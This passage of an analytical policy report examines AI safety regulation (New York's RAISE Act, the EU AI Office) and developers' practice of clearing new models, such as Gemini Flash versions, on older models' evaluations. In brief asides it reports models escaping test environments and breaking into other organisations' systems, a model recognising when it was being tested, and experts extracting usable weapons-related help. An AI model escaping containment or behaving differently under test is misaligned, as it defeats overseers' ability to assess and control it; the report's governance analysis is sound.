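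IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a summary from an insurance publisher, lists the same contents for the report as California's law, including summaries of risk assessments. New York doesn't require the evidence to come from the new model either. But the act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules to implement it, and those rules might later be more specific.

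New York's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later changes. A lightly adapted version of a frontier model includes the original's operations in its total, so a developer can't argue that the adapted version falls outside the definition. A model below the threshold is not a frontier model under the act, however dangerous it may be.

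As IRMI sets out the definition, catastrophic risk excludes a risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that its model adds no risk because a textbook contains the same information, but not because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers. Cooley reports that New York copied its definition of catastrophic risk from California, so the same restriction applies to arguments about marginal risk in both states.

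### When company frameworks require new tests

The American laws leave so much to company frameworks that it matters what triggers new testing under those frameworks. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with efficiency improvements) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with a plan to regularly test the company's most powerful models and any others that might show an exceptional increase in capability. This plan is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a test is overdue.

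The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't already address. This covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It covers a small update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a change in how OpenAI offers a model only if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The rule is practical, but it works only if someone tests small updates enough to notice an unexpected gain.

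Anthropic has also moved away from numerical thresholds. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Models that met neither condition needed no further testing.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in spring 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports also cover any internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant extra risks. Between reports, a new public model needs its own risk discussion, in a system card or elsewhere, only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model in the latest report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, quotes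 the relevant section of the policy in full.

Under this rule, Anthropic can rely on the last Risk Report for a modest upgrade until the next report comes out. Small upgrades can't accumulate indefinitely without scrutiny, because each new model is compared with the models in the last report, not with the previous release. But Anthropic decides when the difference is significant.

The policy has a separate rule for models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion.

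### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published a discussion of the model's risks the same day. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the discussion probably came too late. Anthropic agreed that the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest Risk Report, so the dispute is about when the duty to publish began.

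The stronger complaint concerns access outside the company. Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 additional organisations received access. The announcement said that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". The post's author sees no principled reason to count the wider release as a public deployment but not this earlier one. The policy doesn't define public deployment, so Anthropic could reply that a small research programme isn't public. That reading is possible but generous, given how much of the world's software those partners run.

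The complaint about internal use is weaker. Anthropic deployed the model internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published the discussion. If it had determined on the first day that the model posed significant extra risks, it would have missed the deadline by about 12 days. But the deadline runs from the date of that determination, and the policy doesn't specify when Anthropic must make it. It is also unclear whether the extra risks were significant, because Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author called this complaint "iffy" and thought the whole matter made little difference to the chance of a catastrophe, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

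For several weeks, outside companies were using Mythos Preview while the latest published Risk Report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic later wrote in its system card that the new model had "the potential to significantly affect our previous risk assessment". The older report was therefore a poor substitute for an assessment of Mythos Preview, whether or not the policy allowed Anthropic to rely on it. A clear definition of public deployment would have settled most of the argument, as would a rule that Anthropic must assess a model's risks before using it internally.

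### EU enforcement in late 2026

Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. The binding duties come from the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the AI Office's main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

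The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they included extra questions for providers of the most advanced models about their duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents over the summer in which their models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

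By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Any case may therefore depend on that exemption and not settle what evidence a release needs.

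The Office's other difficulty is how much discretion developers have. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena argues that companies choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. This claim is a little too strong for the Code's signatories, who have to keep a record of key decisions and show it to the Office on request, though the Office has to know what to ask for.

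In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and a number of politicians and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Verification matters most for models that qualify under Appendix 2, because the developer can run all the comparison benchmarks itself and no outside evaluator has to repeat them. The Office could repeat them under its new powers.

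## How is one model cleared on another model's results?

The model cards for Google's Flash models, the faster, cheaper members of its Gemini family, are the clearest public example of the reference-model argument in regular use. Google DeepMind published cards for five models in the main Flash line between December 2025 and September 2026. Only one reports a full assessment of that model's own severe risks. For the other four, the company relied on tests of another Gemini model and argued that the new one was unlikely to be dangerous either.

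### The Gemini Flash cards

The first card in the series, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is "less capable". The next two, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had assessed in February. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google also ran extra cyber tests on both new models and found them below the capability threshold.

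Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) then gives that model's own results in every area the company's safety framework covers. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again borrows evidence, this time from 3.7 Flash. The dates in the table come from *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards.

| Model | Date of card | Results Google relied on | Google's reason | Tests of the new model against thresholds, as reported |
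|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Less capable | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cyber only |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase | Cyber only |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Its own | Not needed | All areas |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase | None |

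In the first card, Google's reason was that the model was less capable than one that had passed, and it is hard to see how such a model could fail. In later cards, Google makes the weaker claim that the new model "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers. A model can meet this description and still be stronger than its reference model, as long as the gains are small or fall outside those areas.

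A sixth card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), fits the simple pattern. Published in March for an even cheaper model, it relies on 3.1 Pro's results because Flash-Lite is less capable. The public scores support this: Flash-Lite scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the 3.5 Flash card lists 3.1 Pro at 44.4%. Flash-Lite also scored lower on the other tests that appear in both cards, which cover charts, images and long documents. If Flash-Lite counts, five of six cards borrow their main result.

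Google at least avoided a chain of comparisons in which small gains could add up unnoticed. It had fully assessed all three of its reference models (3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash), and it compared 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro rather than with 3.5 Flash, whose own assessment relied on borrowed results.

The practice predates Gemini 3. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". In the same article, an AI governance expert warned that versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

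The Gemini 4 family also began with a full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and includes independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In November, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced three more models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). They came out within nine days of each other, about a month after Argon, so Argon would be the natural reference for all three.

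### The argument and its premises

Spelled out in full, the reference-model argument has four premises:

1. The developer tested the reference model well and found its risks acceptable.
2. The new model is no stronger than the reference in any domain where more ability would mean more risk.
3. The new model has no tools or uses that open up a risk the reference model didn't pose.
4. The new model's safeguards are no weaker than the reference model's.

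If all four premises are true, the new model's risks should be acceptable as well. Only the premise about the reference model can rest entirely on old evidence. The other three compare the two models, so assessors have to examine the new one.

How much the premise about safeguards matters depends on why the reference model passed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the framework's capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities that a severe risk would require. If the reference passed for this reason, weaker safeguards on the new model would be regrettable but wouldn't change the verdict. But if the reference reached a threshold and passed only because its safeguards held, as with Anthropic's models that may have crossed CB-1, the whole argument depends on the new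 model's safeguards being as good.

Google's version also relaxes the premise about ability from "no stronger" to "not materially stronger", which can be reasonable if the reference model was far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the company's strategy a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the capability threshold.

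Suppose, using invented numbers, that the capability threshold is 100 and Google sets the alert threshold at 80 because it expects no model to gain 20 points before the next round. The next model could gain almost 30 points over a reference model at 70 and stay below the capability threshold, but it could gain less than 15 over a reference at 85, which is less than Google was allowing for. Once a reference has passed the alert threshold, the buffer no longer justifies skipping tests of the next model. This is presumably why Google tested 3.5 and 3.6 Flash for cyber abilities but not for the rest.

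### Gemini 3.6 Flash against Gemini 3.1 Pro

The premise about the reference model is fairly well supported here. In February, Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, where the model spends more computation on each problem. The model stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyberattacks, where Google did additional testing with and without Deep Think. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold for AI research. On one of those tasks, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

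For details of the evaluations, the 3.1 Pro card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which also relies on some borrowed evidence. Google ran its full set of tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on a "similar earlier version" of 3 Pro, then did limited further testing on the final one. External testers also used the earlier version. As useful background, Google cited a laboratory trial with novices that had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google discloses all of this, and none of it is improper, but some of the report's results come from another build or another model and so are not direct evidence about 3 Pro.

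Another problem is that the thresholds changed. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch significant risks at a lower level of ability than the critical levels do. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to act undetected and to understand its own circumstances). The published results for 3.1 Pro are from February and cover only the critical levels, so they can't show that a later model is below the new ones. Google makes no claim about tracked levels in the 3.6 Flash card, published three months after the change.

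The premise about ability is harder to accept. Google's own table in the 3.6 Flash card compares the two models on eight public benchmarks, two of which have two scores each:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 42.6% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 12% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Varied coding tasks | 54.2% | 58.7% |
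| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 | Knowledge work (Elo rating) | 965 | 1421 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| CharXiv, no tools | Reading complex charts | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| CharXiv, with tools | Reading complex charts | 83.2% | 89.4% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Using long documents | 84.9% | 91.8% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Using very long documents | 26.3% | 54.0% |

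The newer model is ahead of 3.1 Pro on all ten scores. Its MLE-Bench score is one and a half times as high, and its DeepSWE score is about four times as high. Google DeepMind nonetheless says in the same card that it chose to assess 3.1 Pro because that was "the most generally capable model" at the time of publication.

The table probably makes 3.6 Flash look somewhat better than it is, since developers choose which benchmarks to publish. Two months earlier, 3.5 Flash had scored below 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the table for 3.6 includes neither test. The newer model may therefore have been better at long tasks without being better at hard reasoning, which would fit Google's remark that it "excels at agents and coding".

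The models' lineage doesn't support the argument either. Google developed 3.6 Flash from 3 Pro by way of 3 Flash and then 3.5 Flash. The reference model that Google tested, 3.1 Pro, is a separate offshoot of 3 Pro, so 3.6 Flash is not a lightly adapted copy of 3.1 Pro.

Tools and uses changed less. Google offers both models through much the same apps and developer services, though it recommends 3.6 Flash for "multi-week enterprise processes" and doesn't mention anything so long for 3.1 Pro. The newer model is also cheaper, at $7.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $12 for 3.1 Pro. Price matters because Google considers how far a model could cut the cost of a serious attack when it analyzes cyber risk, and a cheaper model with the same skill could cut that cost further. The extra cyber tests may have allowed for this, but the card gives no details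 of them.

Google reports that it strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, but it doesn't publish measurements comparing them with 3.1 Pro's. Its automated safety scores compare 3.6 Flash with 3.5 Flash and mostly concern everyday content policies.

### What public benchmarks can and can't settle

None of the benchmarks in the table is one of Google's internal risk tests. A model that gets better at fixing software doesn't necessarily know more about growing viruses, so most of the table has little bearing on CBRN weapons. Coding skill is more relevant to cyberattacks, and Google tested the new model in that domain. The lack of testing is most worrying for AI research, because the framework treats a model's ability to speed up or automate that research as a severe risk in its own right, and machine-learning engineering is a large part of the work. 3.6 Flash made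 one of its biggest gains on public benchmarks in this domain, but the card reports no specific test for it.

This has several possible answers. Google has measured this domain with RE-Bench, and a model can improve a lot on MLE-Bench without improving as much on RE-Bench. The safety tests of 3.1 Pro mostly used Deep Think, whereas the scores in the table appear to come from its ordinary mode, so 3.1 Pro was probably stronger in the safety tests than it looks in the table. The framework also lets Google judge this domain partly by how much its models are speeding up its own research, which outsiders can't see.

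Google may have run more tests than it reported. Five days before the 3.6 Flash card came out, Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had reached a critical level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that she based this on evaluations Google runs throughout development. The confidential Model Report for the EU's AI Office might also contain such results.

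The framework's rule on retesting makes the missing explanation more important. Since April 2026, Google has required a new full assessment of a later version only under two conditions. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google must believe the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Under the rule Google DeepMind described in November 2025, the first condition was enough.

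Google decides whether performance has risen materially by looking at facts such as a model's size and origins and its scores on general benchmarks. By that standard, going from 12% to 49% on long software projects looks material. But the sentence in the 3.6 Flash card covers only increases in the framework's domains. Google may have thought that the new model hadn't improved in those domains, or that it had improved too little to matter. The first claim needs a comparison of test scores, and the second also needs an explanation of how much more ability an attacker would require. The card provides neither, so readers have to trust Google's conclusion.

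The benchmark condition in Appendix 2 of the EU Code is stricter, since it allows only small gains over the reference. Gains of 21 and 37 percentage points are not small, so 3.6 Flash would have trouble qualifying as "similarly safe or safer" for any risk to which either benchmark is relevant. MLE-Bench seems relevant to loss of control but hardly to biological weapons. Google doesn't mention Appendix 2 in the card and may never have relied on it, in which case the ordinary duties would apply.

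A more basic problem for close comparisons is that a reference model's reported score can change. Google DeepMind reported 70.3% for 3.1 Pro on Terminal-bench 2.1 in the May card and 73.8% in the July card, and named the same testing software both times. The score for 3.5 Flash stayed at 76.2%, so its lead fell from 5.9 points to 2.4. Google may have rerun the test with better settings, but neither card explains the difference. A shift of 3.5 points can't account for the gaps on MLE-Bench or DeepSWE, but it could easily decide whether two closely matched models count as equal.

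### Direct tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash

On 13 August, about three weeks after 3.6 Flash, Google published the card for 3.7 Flash with results in each domain. Google described the model as having "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which may be why it decided that borrowed results were no longer enough. In an early copy of the card, Google wrote that the full report would be "published shortly", so at first the public had only Google DeepMind's summary table.

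Google's 3.7 Flash reached no capability threshold and no tracked level. It did reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as its predecessors had, and the one for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not reached in February. Google had experts try to extract dangerous help from 3.7 Flash, and some of them got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the capability threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

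The results in other domains were less concerning. The model could influence people's beliefs and behaviour somewhat in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the alert threshold. It could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't combine them into a research project without human help. It was about as good at stealth as 3.1 Pro and better at situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test but couldn't get round the restrictions.

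The evidence doesn't show that 3.6 Flash was cleared despite having the same biological abilities as the newer model. The newer model was better at most things, including biology. Its score on LABBench2, a test of practical research tasks, rose from 76.1% to 82.1%. It may have crossed the alert threshold because of those improvements. Google could also have changed the alert threshold or tested harder than it had in February. It had revised its CBRN assessments before. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold under an older version of the framework, and the later Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach it under a newer version that Google considered better calibrated to real-world harm.

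If anything, the August results support Google's July conclusion that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level, since 3.7 Flash, a generally stronger successor, didn't reach one. 3.7 Flash also stayed below the alert threshold for AI research, which makes the earlier doubt about that area look less serious.

It is still unclear whether 3.6 Flash had already reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google treats reaching an alert threshold as a reason for closer testing, as it did for cyber. If 3.6 Flash had reached it, the model should have had extra CBRN tests before release, even though it would probably have passed them. Google could find out by giving 3.6 Flash to the same experts with the same scenarios. Without that test, the conclusion of the July argument is probably right, but it rests on a comparison that nobody outside the company can check.

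### A narrower margin for Gemini 3.8 Flash

In some ways, 3.8 Flash has a better reference model than 3.6 Flash did. Google built 3.8 Flash directly on 3.7 Flash, which it had assessed weeks earlier under the current framework, including the tracked levels. The 3.1 Pro results were five months old when Google used them for 3.6 Flash.

But the new reference, 3.7 Flash, was also closer to the thresholds. Google reported that it had reached the alert threshold in two domains, so the safety buffer no longer covered a successor in either. For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google had responded to one such alert with extra tests. The 3.8 Flash card mentions no extra tests for cyber or CBRN. It says that Google's assessments, which it doesn't describe, found no material increase in the framework's domains, and it claims improvements in software engineering. The card is short, so Google may well have run the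 tests and left them out, but this is the release where readers would most want to see them.

The card is also a reminder that a closely related model can have slightly weaker safeguards. On Google's automated test of content safety across languages, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind calls this a slight regression, and its manual review found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. The test covers ordinary safety policies, so it provides little evidence about weapons, but Google found the regression only because it ran the test on the new model.

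### What borrowing saves

A full assessment takes a lot of scarce expertise. For Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN tests alone, Google used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and detailed scenarios in which experts tried to get more from the model than they could from the web. Outside specialists then ran their own tests. Assessing manipulation requires experiments with human participants. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but 3.8 Flash came out 20 calendar days after 3.7 Flash. If every update needed the full set of tests, Google would have to release updates less often or test each one less thoroughly.

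Much of that work would also be wasted, since weeks of testing by virologists would reveal little about 3.1 Flash-Lite when a far stronger model had already fallen short. The virologists' time is better spent on the strongest model, or on one with an unusual new ability.

Slower releases can also reduce safety. According to Google, 3.6 Flash had stronger protections against misuse than before and scored 5.45 percentage points better than 3.5 Flash on content safety across languages. A long assessment of 3.6 Flash would have kept the less protected model in use for longer.

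These are good reasons to skip the most demanding tests for a modest update, but they don't apply to the quick ones. The framework says that Google may run "light-weight versions" of its risk tests, including automated benchmarks, when it checks whether a later version needs a full assessment. For 3.6 Flash, Google could have published a few of these scores next to 3.1 Pro's. A table with one or two rows for each domain would have taken less space than the general benchmarks and supported the one premise that those benchmarks put in doubt.

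### Borrowing that adds protection

In the cases above, developers used borrowed results to justify doing less. A developer can also assume, from another model or from inconclusive tests, that a new model is dangerous and apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the stronger safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic more clearly borrowed from another model when it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the biological safeguards of Claude Opus 5.

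Google has a similar category. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it places the model in this category and adds matching protections. Google initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons, but after further analysis it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

A developer needs much less evidence to extend one model's safeguards to another than to clear one model on another's results. To clear Sonnet 5.5 on Opus 5's results, Anthropic would have to show that Sonnet was no more dangerous than Opus. It can give Sonnet the same safeguards if it thinks Sonnet might be dangerous enough to need them. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a developer is too cautious, its model will refuse some biologists it should have helped, and the company will pay for filters it didn't need,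 but it can relax these precautions once it has better tests. If it wrongly clears a model, someone may get help with a weapon, and the developer can't take back the answer the model gave.

Even with this kind of caution, safeguards that were strong enough for Opus 5 might be too weak for a more capable model, and filters can fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. Putting a model in the High category also doesn't establish how far above the threshold it is. OpenAI faced that question in 2026, when it could no longer rule out that its models had reached the next category up.

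## Which claims about threats and capabilities hold across models?

Google borrowed a whole verdict when it cleared Gemini 3.6 Flash based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. A developer can also borrow single findings, such as one study's account of why amateurs fail at biology and another's measurement of how much chatbots helped them, and combine them into an argument. The argument can fail even if each finding is sound, because the two studies may not be about the same thing.

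### Why sound findings may not form an argument

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, expresses the problem as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if the evidence for each of two consecutive inferences in an argument is good enough for its intended use, the evidence for the combined inference may not be. Reynolds uses "projectibility" for whether the evidence justifies extending a particular conclusion from observed cases to unobserved ones. A test can't be projectible in general, because projectibility depends on which new cases someone wants to extend the conclusion to.

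In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the materials. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that looks up its own sources. If that tool misses an important case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, a fifth of the finished memos are still seriously flawed. Both percentages are correct, but neither study measured how often the tool misses important cases.

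Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing five fields at each join, where one finding ends and the next begins. This table gives examples of mismatches from biological risk.

| Field | What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system, including its build and tools | A bare model and a model that can search the web |
| Population | The people or cases covered | Undergraduates and trained virologists |
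| Conditions | The setting, instructions and equipment | A fully equipped laboratory and a garage |
| Outcome | What the study measured | A written plan and a successful experiment |
| Period | The dates and versions covered | Summer 2025 and late 2026 |

Even identifying the model being assessed can be difficult. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, while users of its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions. Because the old and new versions share the same names, the system card labels them by month.

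If a field differs, the developer needs separate evidence to bridge the gap. But an argument can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose that novices succeed at an experiment only if a chatbot gives them an accurate protocol. Their chance of success is then:

P(success | model) = P(accurate protocol | model) × P(success | accurate protocol, model)

Suppose a new model writes accurate protocols 80% of the time, and a study of this model and an older one found that novices with accurate protocols succeeded 15% of the time on average. Multiplying the two gives an estimated success rate of 12% for novices using the new model. But the average could combine a 5% success rate with the old model and 25% with the new one, perhaps because the new one also spots mistakes in photographs of the experiment. The correct estimate for the new model would then be 20%. These numbers are invented, but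 Reynolds describes the same error of averaging over a difference that matters for the next step. Other possible errors include ignoring the uncertainty in earlier steps and treating studies that share data as independent.

Reynolds labels each inference as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise.

Under this approach, a developer that updates a model needs to reassess only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed. Reynolds concludes that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, rules about which cases count, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the process. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence if the build has changed materially. In a risk assessment, a developer could keep its risk scenarios, test questions and human experts' scores, but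 it would have to run the new model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete list of triggers in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI for models whose parameters anyone can download. They tell developers to retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or release method.

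OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model that it trained from GPT-5.5. It reported new biology results but left out results in other areas because the model's capabilities there were "comparable to GPT-5.5". This saves work where little has changed, but "comparable" is a claim about the new model's capabilities, so a few quick tests outside biology would still have helped readers.

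### Attackers, bottlenecks and past incidents

Claims about attackers are mostly about people, money and materials, so they usually still hold when the model changes. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wrote a one-page attacker profile for each scenario, drawing on real cases. The attacker had $7,500 to spend in three of the four scenarios. The researchers also used the record of past attempts to decide what predicted success rate would be alarming. Amazon could use the same profiles and records for its next model.

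Records of past incidents stay accurate longest, because a new model can't change what has already happened. They become less reliable for predicting future incidents, though, if the model gives attackers new abilities. If most past attackers failed because they lacked skill, their failure rate is a poor guide to how often attackers with a capable assistant will fail.

Claims about bottlenecks are less durable. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skill needed to carry out complex biological protocols as one of the main barriers for novices. That barrier holds only while novices can neither learn the skill quickly nor avoid needing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents already outperform the median human expert on laboratory automation tasks. A person who could automate the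 work would need less manual skill.

Experts can also be wrong about a bottleneck from the start. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices, about half of them using chatbots, attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The researchers had expected cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the novices without chatbots succeeded. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without chatbots would complete the core sequence of three tasks, but only 6.6% did.

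Accounts of cyberattacks can go out of date even faster. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) reported that models had reached "a distinct capability ceiling" in hacking challenges. The models tested, all available by the end of January, solved simpler problems but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, general access to the model would have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser.

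Liu and colleagues' February result still holds for the models they tested, and finding weaknesses in real software differs from solving hacking challenges. But anyone who had borrowed the result to argue that serious attacks still needed human experts would have had to revisit that argument in April. A developer that relies on a bottleneck should therefore give the date of its source and name the ability that would remove the bottleneck. It can then test each new model for that ability.

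### Help from a weaker model

If a weaker model gives people real help with a dangerous task, a stronger one will usually help at least as much. Anthropic used this reasoning when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. It assumes that help increases with general ability when the task, users and access are the same. Under that assumption, if a stronger model gives no real help, a weaker one gives none either, which is the idea behind the reference-model argument. The assumption doesn't imply that a stronger model is harmless whenever a weaker one is.

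The assumption is plausible because models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. But it can fail in several ways.

A model can be stronger overall without being more useful for a particular task. Gupta and colleagues tested a single model in four domains and found that it helped materially only with radiological weapons. They concluded that general benchmarks can't predict how much a model will help in a particular domain.

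A developer can also deliberately reduce the help a model gives attackers. After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the dangerous kinds of help and updated its content moderation. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded any threshold. The later build was less helpful to attackers, though Amazon had no reason to make it less capable in general. Similarly, Anthropic blocks certain biology tasks in Fable 5.1, so a member of the public might get more help with them from a weaker model without those restrictions.

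Users may benefit little from a stronger model if they don't know what to ask it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the chatbots more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image.

Measured uplift can also shrink because the comparison has changed. Gupta and colleagues define uplift relative to what people can do with other public tools, so if those tools improve, a new model can give as much help as its predecessor and still score lower on uplift.

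These problems matter less when a developer borrows a finding only to add safeguards. The more serious mistake is to assume that an old finding that a model gave no significant help still holds. This mistake is easy to make with large uplift trials because their results arrive so late.

### Uplift trials and the models they test

The organisation Active Site ran the laboratory trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. No participant received a protocol or help from a scientist.

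Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit. Other results suggested a smaller effect. More people in the chatbot group succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A post-trial analysis of all the tasks pooled together estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

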